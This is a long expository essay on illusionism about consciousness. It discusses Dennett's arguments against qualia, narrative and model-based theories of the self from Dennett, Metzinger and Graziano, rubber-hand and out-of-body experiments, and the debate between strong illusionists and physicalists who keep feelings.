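The eye turns light into electrical spikes in nerve cells, a conversion engineers call transduction. The ear does the same with pressure waves, and the nose with molecules. The spikes are much the same for all the senses, yet seeing is nothing like smelling. Even without a theatre, one might therefore think that the brain must turn the spikes back into colours, sounds and smells for the person to experience.

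Dennett called this second conversion "double transduction" and denied that it happens, partly because it would achieve nothing. Nerves move muscles by means of spikes, so if the brain turned spikes into inner colours, it would have to turn the colours back into spikes before the person could say "red" or stop at a traffic light. The original spikes already carried all the information needed for these actions.

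Dennett thought that people who insist that there must be qualia make the same mistake as an imaginary group of Stone Age hunter-gatherers who watch a film and then a DVD. They find little blobs of colour on each frame of the film and are satisfied that there is no magic. The DVD has no coloured pictures on it, so they might well conclude that only magic could get colours out of it. They need to learn that a pattern of differences can stand for a colour without being coloured. The brain needs less than a DVD player does, because only the player has to produce real colours on a screen.

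In another example, a military drone scans its video for red crosses so that it won't fire on ambulances. It can do this by processing digital signals, and a built-in screen that displayed the crosses in red would only add weight. Dennett concluded that a brain doesn't need qualia for colour vision either.

Many people who believe in feelings could accept all this. A philosopher who thinks that the taste of coffee is a pattern of activity in the brain doesn't expect a second conversion, because she thinks the activity itself has the felt quality. In *Facing up to the hard question of consciousness*, Dennett (2018) concluded that the brain has no place for qualia if they are intrinsic properties that its activity *has*, as opposed to properties that its activity *represents*. The absence of a second conversion doesn't establish this, because spikes might have such properties without any conversion.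 Dennett also needs the lesson of the drone, that properties of this kind would do nothing. His opponents would answer that people's own experience gives them a reason to believe in felt qualities, and that nobody has such a reason in the case of drones.

### Virtual glue and mental paint

If the brain has no colours in it, it must represent them in some other way. Dennett's model for this was TeX, a typesetting program that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote and many scientific publishers use. Knuth invented virtual glue to space the words on a line evenly. The program puts a dab of it between each pair of words, then stretches the glue by virtually pulling on the ends of the line until the line fits between the margins. Nothing in the computer is sticky or elastic. The glue has only the properties that Knuth wrote into it, so it has no smell, although he could have given it a virtual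 one.

Dennett used this example to answer Ned Block, one of the best-known defenders of qualia. Block believes in what he calls mental paint, properties of an experience itself in addition to the properties of whatever the experience is about. Similarly, a portrait represents a woman with brown eyes but also has properties of its own, such as being made of oil on canvas. Dennett quotes a correspondent, Richard Power, who pointed out that we can see both the paint and the woman in a portrait, but with our own perceptions we are aware only of what they represent. Power thought that we then invent a medium for them by taking features of the things we perceive and giving them to "some kind of spiritual or ghostly substance".

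Dennett suggested that mental paint could be virtual paint. The brain might represent a surface as red in a format that its other systems can easily use, just as TeX represents spaces in a format that makes it easy to adjust a line. Block's position leaves room for this, since he doesn't assume that mental paint is intrinsic and denies that anything in the head turns red when someone looks at a red barn. Dennett also argued that Block had abandoned qualia in one traditional sense, because he defends mental paint with experiments rather than by telling people to attend to their experience. That doesn't follow, because someone can be directly aware of a headache and still welcome a scan that confirms it.

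Anyone who believes in virtual paint also has to answer a question that Dennett insisted on, about what the paint does and which parts of the brain use it. Knuth, by comparison, could say exactly what his glue does to a line of text.

### Icons without a screen

Dennett's best-known answer is the user illusion. A computer's desktop shows a folder that the user can drag into a bin. There is no folder inside the machine, and the user can manage her files without knowing what is there. Dennett compares these icons to the qualities that seem simple when we attend to them, such as the smell of violets or a shade of blue. Each quality stands for a great deal of activity in the brain and leaves out nearly all the detail.

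How simple a quality seems depends on how finely we can discriminate, as with the guitar string. Dennett said that if our eyes were as bad at locating things as our noses are, a passing bird would make the whole sky "go all birdish", and nobody could say what birdishness was like. He also cited the musicologist David Huron, who traced the distinctive character of each note in a scale, such as how *do* sounds different from *re*, to structured properties of how the brain represents the notes.

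The simplification helps the brain's subsystems communicate, because they don't share a code. Other subsystems can't necessarily use a pattern of spikes from the one that handles smell, so they need something like a common language. Dennett was more interested in how simple descriptions also let other people know what is going on in our minds. He drew a parallel with Yélî Dnye, the language of about three thousand people on Rossel Island in the South Pacific. It has ninety speech sounds and well over a thousand verb forms, and hardly any adult who moves to the island learns it. The linguist Stephen Levinson thinks it grew so complicated because its speakers rarely had to talk to outsiders, who would have forced them to simplify it. Dennett proposed that the need to explain ourselves to one another has simplified our picture of our own minds in the same way.

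He offered this as speculation, and it rests on a speculative account of one language. It might explain why people describe smells so crudely, but it is less clear that it explains why a smell seems simple to someone who isn't trying to describe it. Dennett accepted that the social part of his account could apply only to human beings.

The comparison with a desktop fails in several ways, some of which Dennett pointed out. A desktop appears on a screen that a person looks at. By Dennett's own argument, the brain has no screen and no single inner witness to look at one, so it is unclear who is subject to the illusion. Dennett also admitted in 2018 that brains and computers run virtual machines in very different ways. A virtual machine is a machine that exists only because a program makes the hardware behave like it. A computer's memory consists of identical switches that work in lockstep, each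 with a fixed address, whereas neurons differ from one another, work partly independently and have no common clock. Dennett found no obvious counterpart in the brain to the layers of programming behind Knuth's glue.

### Why babies look cute

To explain why people believe in qualia, Dennett turned to David Hume's account of causation. When a ball breaks a window, we think we see the ball make the window break. Hume thought we see only the ball arrive and the window break. In his account, after many similar cases we come to expect the second event when we see the first, and we mistake this expectation for something in the events themselves. Dennett called this Hume's strange inversion and applied it to other qualities. We think we like honey because it is sweet and laugh at a joke because it is funny. In Dennett's view, our reactions make these qualities seem to be in the honey and the joke.

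Dennett used a theory that describes the brain as a predictor to explain how it might seem to us that there are qualia. *Qualia explained away*, Baßler's 2015 commentary on Dennett's paper, summarizes the theory. In this theory, the brain keeps a model of the world in several layers, and each layer predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction fails, an error signal travels up and the brain revises the model. The theory's supporters think these revisions follow Bayes' theorem, the rule for how far new evidence should change an earlier estimate.

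Dennett added that we are among the things our brains need to predict. A baby's facial proportions give an adult the urge to cuddle, protect and coo over it, and her brain predicts these urges. When she looks into the crib and the urges come as predicted, there is no error signal. Her brain treats this as confirmation that the baby has the property it expected, and for Dennett, that is all there is to her experiencing the baby as cute.

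The brain's predictions about its own reactions are essential to this account. Without them, the baby's face could still make an adult protective, but she wouldn't notice any cuteness or be able to talk about it. Dennett compared this to the control system of a bank of lifts, which has to distinguish many situations to work, although nothing is apparent to the lifts.

The account works well for cuteness, since few people would expect a baby to be cute if nobody were disposed to coo over it. It is harder to extend to feelings in general. Hume explained away something in the outside world by appealing to a feeling in the mind. Dennett wants to explain away the feeling too, so he can't simply adopt Hume's account. He put "felt" in quotation marks when he wrote about the urge to cuddle, but a realist will want to know why having the urge feels like anything. Dennett has to say that this feeling,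 too, consists only of dispositions and predictions. He also says little in the 2015 paper about how people get from seeing cuteness in a baby to believing that their own experience has a private quality.

### Which comes first

Dennett argued in 2015 that if there were qualia, they would have to be effects of our judgments. In his view, believers in qualia get this backwards when they think that the drinker judges her coffee bitter because of how it tastes to her.

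Dennett's example is an afterimage. Someone stares at an American flag printed in the wrong colours, looks away and seems to see one with red stripes. She may be sure that one of the stripes touches the cross in the centre of her view, but there is nothing red and striped in front of her or in her brain. Dennett argued that she can seem to see a red stripe without there being one anywhere, because patterns of neural spikes can lead her brain to judge that there is one, and that judgement is enough. If her brain then produced a quale of red, it would first have to work out from the spikes that the quale should be red. Likewise, in colour phi, the brain has to detect the green spot before it can come up with a spot that turns green halfway.

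Dennett also told a story about Block, who had taken a test of which side of his brain handles language. Words and nonsense words flashed up on the left or right of a screen, and Block had to press a button to show whether each was a real word. Like most people, he did better with those on the right. He said that the ones on the left had looked blurry. Dennett asked whether they looked blurry because he was having difficulty with them, or whether he had difficulty because they were blurry. Block agreed that he couldn't tell by introspection. Since there was presumably nothing wrong with the left half of the lens in each of Block's eyes, Dennett thought it very likely that the difficulty had made the words seem blurry.

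The argument depends on what counts as a judgment. Dennett deliberately used the word both for a drone's detection of a red cross and for whatever in a brain leads someone to say "I seem to see a red stripe". Nobody disputes that the brain must detect colours before a person can be aware of them. But Block could say that this unconscious detection produces the experience, and that the experience then causes the person to judge that she is having it. Qualia would then come after one kind of judgment and before the other. The blurred words are better evidence for Dennett, because the felt quality itself may have come from Block's trouble with the task. But this is a single case, and the theory requires the same to be true of every felt quality.

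Phenomenologists, philosophers in the tradition of Edmund Husserl, also reject Dennett's order of events. As Feyaerts and Vanheule explain, phenomenologists would first describe the moving spot exactly as it appears, and only then ask what causes it. They hold that how things appear makes our beliefs about them possible, not the other way round. But like Dennett, Husserl thought it a mistake to suppose that when we see a chair we are really aware of an inner picture of one.

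The philosopher Michael Tye accepts most of what Dennett says about the flag. There are no red stripes, only a representation of them, which is neither red nor striped. But an illusion occurs when something appears other than it is, and in *The Grand Illusion*, Tye (2018) argues that if consciousness were an illusion, nothing could appear any way at all. He says instead that seeming to see a red stripe is a real state of mind, and that it becomes a conscious experience through its role in a global workspace. Dennett also thinks that people really do seem to see red stripes, so the two nearly agree on this example. They disagree about whether such a state, described entirely by what it represents and what it does, counts as the experience we thought we had.

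### Mr Clapgras

Colours look like the hardest case for an account based on reactions. We expect to want to cuddle a baby, but we don't seem to expect to behave in any particular way when we see navy blue. Dennett ended the 2015 paper with a thought experiment meant to show that we do have such expectations but usually don't notice them.

Dennett imagined a Mr Clapgras, who wakes up one morning with all his emotional reactions to colours reversed. He can still name and sort colours, but the world disgusts him, and food looks so terrible that he has to eat blindfolded. He can't think why anyone would call shocking pink shocking. A fresh egg in the frying pan no longer makes him smile, and his obnoxious neighbour's lime green convertible no longer annoys him. Dennett named him after Capgras delusion, in which a patient thinks that an impostor has replaced someone close to him. Like such a patient,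 Clapgras senses that something is badly wrong. Dennett argued that Clapgras could be surprised only if he had been expecting something else, so seeing a colour must ordinarily involve expectations about how one will react to it.

The story makes it plausible that these expectations exist and that they contribute to how colours seem, but it doesn't show that seeing a colour involves nothing else. Like Chase with his coffee, Clapgras might say that pink looks exactly as it always has but that he now reacts to it differently. Dennett would ask him how he knows, but then the story relies on the earlier arguments against qualia and can't independently support them.

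### A story about apples

Baßler agrees with Dennett and wrote his commentary to fill gaps in the argument. He lists five questions that the 2015 paper leaves open. Why would a brain keep track of its own dispositions, and how does it do so? How could this ability have evolved in small steps? Why would the brain mistake its own dispositions for properties of other things? And why do people care so much about qualia, when nobody minded giving up the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light?

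Dennett answers with an imaginary history. Some creatures compete for scarce food, so it helps them to predict what their rivals will do. Treating an apple as having a property that draws creatures towards it is simpler than working out each rival's beliefs and desires. Later they begin to communicate, and they need to predict their own behaviour so that they can hide their plans from some creatures and share them with others. They apply the same model to themselves and come to believe that they approach apples because apples are sweet. Then they develop science, which finds no such sweetness in apples and no cuteness in babies. They build a robot that responds to babies' faces as they do, but they feel that it is not responding to the cuteness. Since the cuteness isn't in the baby, their philosophers decide that it must be in themselves.

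These creatures would believe in properties that seem simple, directly known and impossible to reduce to anything physical. They would also think these properties important, because their model treats them as the causes of nearly everything the creatures do. This is close to what people say about qualia. Baßler concedes that his account is in some sense "only a just-so story", although he finds the evolutionary pressures in it very plausible. The account explains why the creatures would place sweetness in apples. Its last step is weaker. It relies on science and philosophy to move the property from the apple into the mind, but people who have studied neither seem to find it obvious that a pain or a taste is something they feel.

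### And then what happens?

In the 2018 paper, Dennett turned his question about what qualia do into a general method. He summed up his hard question as "And then what happens?" Suppose the bitterness of the coffee has become conscious. The drinker may reach for the sugar, remember a café in Lisbon or tell a friend that she can't describe the taste. Researchers have to explain how neurons produce each of these effects, without assuming an inner taster who appreciates the bitterness first. Dennett expected the hard problem to disappear gradually as they found these explanations.

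Dennett thought that researchers rarely ask the question because of how they design experiments. They can control a stimulus precisely, so they start at the senses and work inwards. They also limit how people may respond, for example by having them press one button for a tone and another for a click. Outside the laboratory, almost anything can follow from a conscious thought. Dennett imagined asking people in a brain scanner to invent funny captions for *New Yorker* cartoons, and predicted that their responses would vary too much to analyse statistically.

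Researchers also tend to stop once a content seems to reach the person, as though introspection could take over from there. Dennett gave a reason to distrust this. If someone asks whether you have ever eaten a live frog, you know at once that you haven't, though you can't have checked a list of everything you have never done. He suggested that your brain relies on something like the knowledge that you would remember it if you had. The answer feels immediate, but you reached it by a kind of unnoticed inference. Knowledge of your own experience might likewise seem direct when it isn't. The example doesn't show that it *is* indirect, since knowing how coffee tastes now is quite different from knowing that you have never eaten a frog.

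Dennett's question also applies to his own theory. He said that scientists take out "intelligence-loans" when they describe part of the brain as interpreting information before they can explain mechanically how it does so. He thought such loans acceptable in a young science if they could be repaid. His own theory still has several to repay, because it refers to judgments, predictions and virtual paint without identifying the circuits that make the judgments or use the paint. Dennett called the idea that the brain runs virtual machines of this kind "a very promising hunch". Knuth's glue shows that the hunch is coherent, since it imitates a material without having its physical properties, but it isn't evidence that brains do the same.

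Critics are therefore largely right that the account relies on mechanisms nobody has found. Neuroscientists might still find them, but even a full set would not satisfy Chalmers, because it would explain only functions.

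## The self as a model, and who is subject to the illusion

If the brain has no Cartesian Theatre, it has no inner observer to watch the user illusion. Yet someone drinking coffee is as sure that she is the one tasting it as that it has a taste. Dennett treated this conviction much as he treated the belief in qualia, arguing that the self is something people posit to make sense of what they do.

### The centre of narrative gravity

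Physicists use a chair's centre of gravity, the point around which its weight balances, to explain when a tipped chair will fall over and when it will drop back onto its legs. The chair falls once that point is no longer above its base. A centre of gravity has a position but no mass or colour, and someone who took the chair apart would not find it among the pieces. Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, called it "a theorist's fiction". He didn't mean this as a criticism, because the fiction has a precise and useful role in physics.

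A centre of gravity can also move in a way that no physical object can. If you stick a lump of gum on the handle of a water jug, the jug's centre of gravity shifts without passing through the points in between. Dennett imagined an engine whose centre of gravity followed the same path as one iron atom in the crankshaft. He thought it would still be a mistake to say that the centre of gravity was that atom.

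Dennett thought we posit selves in the same way. Human behaviour is complicated, and we understand it much better if we organise our interpretation around a self with a past and desires. We also do this for ourselves, which he considered at least as hard as doing it for others. A self even has a rough location, since three people on a park bench are three selves in a row. But he thought we shouldn't expect neuroscientists to narrow that location down to a single cell in the hippocampus.

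Because a self is much more complicated than a centre of gravity, Dennett also compared it to a character in a novel. He borrowed an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who asked whether Sherlock Holmes had three nostrils. Conan Doyle never says, but readers can safely assume that Holmes had an ordinary nose. The question of whether he had a mole on his left shoulder blade has no answer, because nothing in the stories settles it. Aristotle was a real person, so he either had such a mole or didn't, even if nobody can ever find out.

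If selves are like fictional characters, some questions about a self have no answer until someone supplies one. Dennett imagined readers asking John Updike to write another novel about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom. Updike would be making up new facts rather than revealing ones he had kept to himself, and Rabbit would become a more definite character. Dennett thought that people constantly make one another's selves more definite in this way. Suppose a friend asks a woman whether she left her job because of the pay or because she was bored. Perhaps neither was *the* reason until she answered, but her answer gives her a version of events that she will repeat and act on.

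Other people's questions help to shape the self. In later work Dennett went further and suggested that we have the inner viewpoint we do because other people need to know what we think. In 1992 he adapted a speculative history from Julian Jaynes, in which our ancestors got into the habit of asking for help aloud. One day someone asked a question while alone, heard it, and found an answer. One part of the brain had a problem that another part could solve, and the spoken question linked them through the mouth and ears. People later learned to do this silently, and much conscious thought still resembles talking to oneself. This might explain why we find it natural to put our thoughts into words. It accounts less well for whatever infants and other animals feel, since they don't explain themselves to anyone.

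Dennett's evidence that parts of the brain communicate badly came from Michael Gazzaniga's research on split-brain patients. Surgeons had cut the main connection between these patients' left and right hemispheres. In one experiment, patients felt an object in a closed bag with the left hand and tried to name it. Touch signals from the left hand go to the right hemisphere, but the left hemisphere normally controls speech. When the object was a pencil, some patients pressed its point hard into the palm. Pain signals reach both hemispheres, so the left now had enough information for the patient to start guessing. The right hemisphere could then make the patient smile when a guess came close. Gazzaniga thought it likely that ordinary brains are also collections of partly independent systems, and that the operation had only exposed this. Dennett agreed, and concluded that people seem more unified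 than they are because they try to fit everything they do into one good story.

### A story without a teller

Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby-Dick*, is fictional, but a real man made him up. If a self is also a character in a story, it seems that someone must be telling the story. The teller would then be the kind of self Dennett wanted to do without.

Dennett answered with a thought experiment about a computer that writes novels, whose designers haven't chosen a plot. It prints the autobiography of a character named Gilbert, which begins "Call me Gilbert". Dennett stipulated that the machine is not conscious, so no self invented Gilbert.

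He then supposed that the computer had wheels and a camera, and that Gilbert's adventures began to match the robot's. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, Gilbert's story soon includes someone who looks like you hitting him with a bat. If the robot gets locked in a closet, it calls for help, and if you let it out, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Love, Gilbert". Dennett thought that a human brain, like the computer, produces the story of a self without knowing what it is doing.

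This answers the objection by showing that a process with no self in it can produce a coherent first-person story, one that follows a real body closely enough to be useful to other people. But since the machine isn't conscious, a believer in qualia can accept all this and point out that Gilbert's story leaves out the feeling of pain, which she has when someone hits her with a bat.

Other critics agree that there is no inner self but doubt that a story can take its place. Hiller, in *Why Narratives Can't Create Selves*, points out that a novel can use one name throughout without being about one person. Halfway through a book about "Eve", we might learn that the girl on the farm and the student in the city were different women. Hiller also uses the example of Holmes's nose against Dennett. The example relies on our assuming that a character is like a normal human being unless the author tells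 us otherwise. If normal human minds are as disunified as Dennett believed, we should assume that the character in a life story is disunified too. Dennett could reply that Gilbert is one character because his story follows one robot. That seems reasonable, but then the unity comes from the robot's body rather than the story.

Sebo objects in *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity* that the hero of someone's life story may explain nothing about that person. Suppose Tim thinks of himself as a loving brother because he has suppressed his memories of being cruel. We can't explain why Tim punched his brother by saying that the Tim in his story is loving. Sebo proposes instead that a self is a simple set of dispositions at the centre of a person's many shifting dispositions, rather like an average. People try to describe this centre when they talk about themselves, but they can get it wrong.

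Sebo's objection reveals a tension between Dennett's comparisons of the self to a centre of gravity and to Sherlock Holmes. A chair's centre of gravity always has a definite position, which depends on the chair and not on what anyone says about it. Holmes has only the features that the stories and their readers give him, and some questions about him have no answer. A self can't be like both in these respects. But neither Hiller nor Sebo argues for an observer inside the brain, so their dispute doesn't support the idea that there is one.

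### Metzinger's self-model

In Dennett's account, the self depends on language because it is the main character in a story. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger starts with something more basic, the brain's model of the organism it belongs to. This self-model can include the organism's thoughts and emotions, but its simplest form represents the body.

Blanke and Metzinger (2009), in *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, asked what a creature needs, at minimum, to experience being someone. They proposed that it must identify with a body as a whole, experience itself as being in a particular place, and perceive the world from a point of view within that body. They argued that it needs neither language nor the experience of controlling its actions.

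Metzinger calls the self-model transparent, meaning that we can't tell by introspection that it is a model, much as we can look through a clean window without noticing the glass. We therefore identify with what it represents and take ourselves to be this body in this place. A representation is opaque if we experience it as a representation. Some patients, for example, see a copy of their own body in front of them but know that it is a hallucination. Blanke and Metzinger suggest that if parts of the body model became opaque, a person would identify with her body less strongly.

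People also experience themselves as interacting with objects, such as looking at a cup or reaching for it. Blanke and Metzinger explain this with a more complex model, in which the organism represents itself as directed at an object. They speculate that this also requires the experience of being able to control one's attention. Their account includes no self in addition to the organism and its modelling. They describe self-representations as "ongoing processes" and deny that these are copies of "some mysterious thing".

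Some of the evidence comes from neurological patients with heautoscopy, who see a second body of their own and may feel that they are in the real body, the illusory one, or both at once. Some say they feel split into two selves. Blanke and Metzinger attribute this to damage that stops the brain from combining information from different senses. The brain's faulty model of the self already accounts for what these patients report. Adding a single, indivisible self that the damage has merely confused about its location would explain nothing more.

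### Rubber hands and displaced bodies

Experimenters can produce milder disturbances in healthy people. In the rubber hand illusion, which psychologists first described in 1998, the participant's own hand is behind a screen and a rubber hand is in view. The experimenter strokes both with brushes at the same time. Many people start to feel the touch on the rubber hand, and some feel that the hand is theirs. They also tend to judge their hidden hand to be closer to the rubber one than it is. As a control, the experimenter strokes the two hands out of sync.

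Lush, Botan and colleagues (2020), in *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand illusion*, tested 353 people, of whom 124 received no hints about what to expect. These 124 rated statements about the illusion from −3 to +3, averaging 0.9 when the brushes moved together and −0.7 when they didn't. Their estimates of their hand's position shifted by 0.93 centimetres in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Coppi, Jensen and Ehrsson (2025), in *Feeling pain from a rubber hand*, caused pain with a laser and found that people also felt the pain closer to the rubber hand.

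Other experiments involve the whole body. Lenggenhager and colleagues (2007), in *Video ergo sum*, filmed participants from behind and showed them the video in a headset, so they saw their own backs in front of them. When participants felt strokes on their backs and saw the same strokes on the virtual body, they felt as if that body were theirs. They also judged themselves to be closer to it than they were. Pomés and Slater (2013), in *Drift and ownership toward a distant virtual body*, note that some critics think people in such studies merely recognise themselves. But according to Blanke and Metzinger, the illusion also occurred with a fake body, in which participants had less reason to recognise themselves, and was weak or absent with a rectangular object.

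Ehrsson (2007), in *The Experimental Induction of Out-of-Body Experiences*, used a similar arrangement to make people seem to themselves to be behind where they actually sat. Participants sat with two cameras two metres behind them and watched the live video in a headset. The experimenter touched each person's chest with a plastic rod, out of view, while moving another rod towards a spot just below the cameras. To the participant, the second rod seemed to touch the chest of someone sitting where the cameras were. Eighteen people rated the statement that they seemed to be some distance behind the image of themselves. Their average rating, on the same scale from −3 to +3, was 2.1 when the rods moved together and 0.5 when they alternated.

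Ehrsson then swung a hammer at the place where the illusory body would be. In a second group of 12 people, sweating, measured by the skin's electrical conductance, increased more if the rods had moved together. They also reported more anxiety, 4.3 out of 10 compared with 2.6. To test whether the matching touches had simply taught people to expect a blow when they saw something coming, Ehrsson touched 11 more people on the real shoulder, where they could see the rod in the video. These people also felt and saw matching touches, but they reacted less to the hammer than they did after the illusion.

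If these results are what they seem, a person's sense of where she is and which body is hers depends on how her brain combines sight and touch. But most of the evidence is what participants said, and they may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to hear.

Lush and colleagues therefore also measured how strongly their participants responded to hypnotic suggestion. These scores accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings of the rubber hand illusion, and about 2% of the variation in how far the hand seemed to move. The researchers suggested that some people unknowingly produce the experience because they expect it. They had also told some participants that the illusion would occur when the brushes moved out of time, but this didn't change their expectations as planned, so the study couldn't establish that expectations cause the illusion.

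In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion* (2022), Ehrsson, Fotopoulou and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that suggestible people had also given higher ratings when the brushes moved out of time. Once they subtracted those ratings, suggestibility no longer predicted the strength of the illusion. Even the least suggestible quarter of participants reported it. They also cited studies in which the illusion disappeared when the two touches were more than about 200 to 300 milliseconds apart, which fits with how the brain combines signals from different senses.

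In a reply, Lush and Seth (2022) objected that people expect a stronger illusion when the brushes move together, so subtracting the control ratings doesn't remove the effect of expectation. Less suggestible people might simply give the answers they think the experimenters want. Lush and Seth also analysed the ownership statement, "I felt as if the rubber hand were my hand", separately. Its average rating was only 0.7, compared with 1.9 and 1.2 for two statements about feeling the touch on the rubber hand. Their analysis predicted clear agreement with the ownership statement only for the most suggestible 31% of people.

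These experiments therefore provide the weakest evidence about ownership, which is what a theory of the self most needs to explain. But a role for suggestion would not necessarily count against Metzinger. If suggestion makes people feel that a rubber hand is theirs, the feeling still depends on how the brain represents the body. It would be a bigger problem for him if participants felt nothing unusual and only said they did to be agreeable.

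### The attention schema

Michael Graziano, a neuroscientist at Princeton, thinks the brain models its own attention as well as the body. By attention he means the process in which some signals in the brain win out over others and gain more influence on what a person thinks and does. He calls the brain's model of this process the attention schema.

Graziano's *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024) explains the idea with the example of a man called Bob, who says there is a red apple in front of him. Light from the apple causes activity in Bob's visual system, which builds a simplified model of the apple. This model informs the brain networks Bob thinks with, and they drive his speech. Bob then adds that he has a subjective experience of the apple. Graziano argues that Bob could not think or say this unless his brain also contained information that represents him as having an experience. Having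 the experience isn't enough, just as Bob's brain has a pattern of blood flow that he can't report because his brain doesn't represent it in a form he can use.

Most theorists ask how neurons produce feelings, but Graziano thinks they neglect the question of how a feeling could then change neural activity so that people can talk about it. He says this would take something like a Geiger counter for consciousness, and nobody has found one.

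This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that feelings are more than brain activity. But some physicalists think that feelings *are* brain states, so they can say that neurons detect a feeling just by responding to the brain state, as neurons normally do. Graziano leaves these physicalists out when he writes that the only explanations of consciousness now available are "magic and illusionism". He also argues that even if feelings did affect the brain's model of them, the model might be as different from them as a paper map is from New York. That may be so, but an inaccurate model can still represent something real.

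If the brain has a model that leads people to say they are conscious, what is it a model of? Graziano considers six answers.

| What the model represents | Graziano's assessment |
|---|---|
| A non-physical essence of experience | Unlikely, because neurons have no known way to detect it |
| Nothing at all | Unlikely, because evolution would not favour a costly model of nothing |
| Integrated information, roughly how far the brain's information forms a unified whole | Possible, but it is unclear whether neurons could detect this or why the brain would need to |
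| The global workspace | Plausible, because such a model would help the brain control behaviour |
| Attention | His own theory, the attention schema |
| The deep, selective processing that the previous three all partly describe | The combined theory that he proposes at the end |

Graziano compares the brain's model of attention with its model of the arm. With his eyes closed, Bob can tell that his arm has a joint in the middle and is up in the air, but he can't learn about its muscles or blood vessels by introspection. His brain's model leaves them out because he doesn't need to know about them to move his arm. Likewise, the brain needs to keep track of its attention to control it, but it doesn't need to represent neurons and synapses. Without these details, the model depicts "a mind vividly possessing something in the moment", and Graziano argues that this is why Bob says he has an awareness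 that doesn't seem physical.

Attention and reported awareness also usually occur together. A driver who says he wasn't conscious of a road sign almost certainly paid it no attention. Researchers have separated the two in the laboratory, though with difficulty. Graziano can explain such cases because he expects the brain's models to be imperfect. People can still feel an amputated arm, for example, and nobody concludes that the brain's model was never a model of the arm. The comparison is fair, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since he can attribute any mismatch to a faulty model.

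*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that artificial agents given a model of their own attention, or attention schema, were better at classifying what other agents were attending to. Their own attention also became easier for others to classify. Pairs of agents did better at painting a scene together, a task that required them to predict each other. The benefit was specific to tasks that involved judging or predicting another agent's attention. These results support the idea that an attention schema would be useful to social animals. They don't test Graziano's most distinctive claim, that people say they have a non-physical awareness because they have such a model.

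Graziano rejects what he calls "hard illusionism", the view that the model represents nothing at all. He could still be a strong illusionist, because strong illusionists also accept that introspection responds to real brain states. His view is closer to the strong illusionism that Frankish defends than to weak illusionism, because he thinks the felt essence Bob describes is a distorted picture of a physical process.

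### Whose illusion is it?

If consciousness is an illusion, it seems that it must fool someone, but if there is no self, it is hard to see who that could be.

Frankish replies that the illusion does not require an observer inside the organism. The woman drinking the coffee is the one who is wrong about her experience, and no illusionist denies that she exists.

Graziano describes how a person could be wrong about her own awareness without having an observer inside her. In his account, she doesn't become conscious of her attention schema. Information in the schema affects the systems that produce her beliefs and speech, and as a result she believes that she has a non-physical awareness. Graziano thinks that asking which part of this process contains consciousness is like asking which part of a car contains its ability to drive.

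On this account, a person under the illusion has a false belief about her own mind. Illusionists therefore need to explain belief without relying on feelings. A thermostat with a faulty sensor may heat a room that is already warm, but few people would say that it is under an illusion. A person does far more with the information in her brain, such as remembering it, reasoning from it and discussing it with others. Illusionists can say that these abilities make her a believer, though some critics think that nothing can seem any way to her unless she feels something.

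Split-brain patients are a complication. When a patient holds a pencil in her left hand but can't name it, it is natural to say that one part of her knows what it is and another doesn't. Dennett was willing to posit two selves in such cases. But Frankish's reply doesn't require the organism to be perfectly unified, because parts of a brain can carry different information without any of them being an inner audience.

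The alternative is to make part of the brain the real subject of experience. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (Heile, 2026) proposes that one system in the brain turns the contents of the brain's model of the world into qualia and uses them to check the model for errors. In this theory, only that system has experiences, and a different one produces speech. The proposal revives the second conversion that Dennett rejected, and it raises the question of how this system experiences its qualia. Heile answers that the experience *is* the system's activity. But if an activity can be an experience without an observer, there is no obvious need for a subject smaller than the whole person.

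### From no self to no qualia

Many people have stopped believing in the self but not in experience. Dennett quotes David Hume, who looked inside himself for a self and always stumbled on some perception instead, "of heat or cold, light or shade, love or hatred, pain or pleasure". Hume took this as a reason to doubt that he had a self, but he didn't doubt the pain and the heat, since he found these when he looked.

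Metzinger takes a similar position. He and Blanke deny that the self is a substance, but they describe the experience of being a self as "a phenomenal property". An illusionist could reinterpret this as a claim about how the brain represents the organism and keep most of the theory. But the theory gives no reason to do so, because one can deny that selves exist without denying that people feel like selves.

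Rejecting the inner self casts doubt on the claim that people know their qualia directly, because a whole organism whose parts communicate imperfectly might not know all of its qualia this way. But rejecting the inner self doesn't cast doubt on the claim that qualia are intrinsic, since a taste could have its quality in itself whether or not there is an inner self to enjoy it.

The conclusion that there are no qualia doesn't follow from the claim that there is no self without a further premise. That premise might be that a feeling needs a subject to feel it, and that only an inner self could be that subject. Illusionists can't easily use this premise, because they say that the subject of the illusion is the whole organism. A realist can reply that the whole organism is also the subject of a pain.

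A better argument treats the self as a precedent. People are convinced that they have an inner self because their brains model them that way, and they are wrong. Perhaps their brains also model their experiences as having felt qualities, and they are wrong about those too. The precedent makes illusionism more credible by giving an example of introspection misleading people about something that seemed obvious. But the two cases may differ. Someone in the rubber hand experiment is wrong about where the touch is and perhaps about whose hand it is on. A realist will say that the participant still feels a touch and can't be mistaken in the same way about the feeling itself.

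A physicalist who thinks that a pain is a brain state with a felt quality of its own can agree with Metzinger that the self is a model and still believe in the pain. To rule this out, the illusionist has to add that the brain only represents felt qualities and that no brain state has them. Dennett relied on this premise when he argued that the brain has no place for intrinsic qualia. The physicalist will reject the premise, and anyone who accepts it can reject qualia without an argument about the self.

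## Strong illusionism and the physicalists who keep feelings

Most physicalists think that pains and tastes are brain states and that these states really feel like something. Frankish argues against them in much of his 2016 paper. He thinks any feeling they could explain in physical terms would no longer be a feeling in the sense they started with, so they should either admit they are illusionists or give up physicalism.

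### A reddish feel

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato and attends to her experience. She may think that the experience has a reddish feel, which philosophers call phenomenal redness. This feel isn't the colour of the tomato's skin, since she could have the same experience in a dream.

A dualist takes the reddish feel of seeing red to be just what it seems, a simple and private quality that no brain scan could reveal. A weak illusionist agrees that the experience has this feel but thinks it is a complicated physical property that introspection wrongly presents as simple and private. A strong illusionist thinks the experience has no reddish feel at all. On this view, a physical property of a person's brain state leads her to believe mistakenly that her experience has one.

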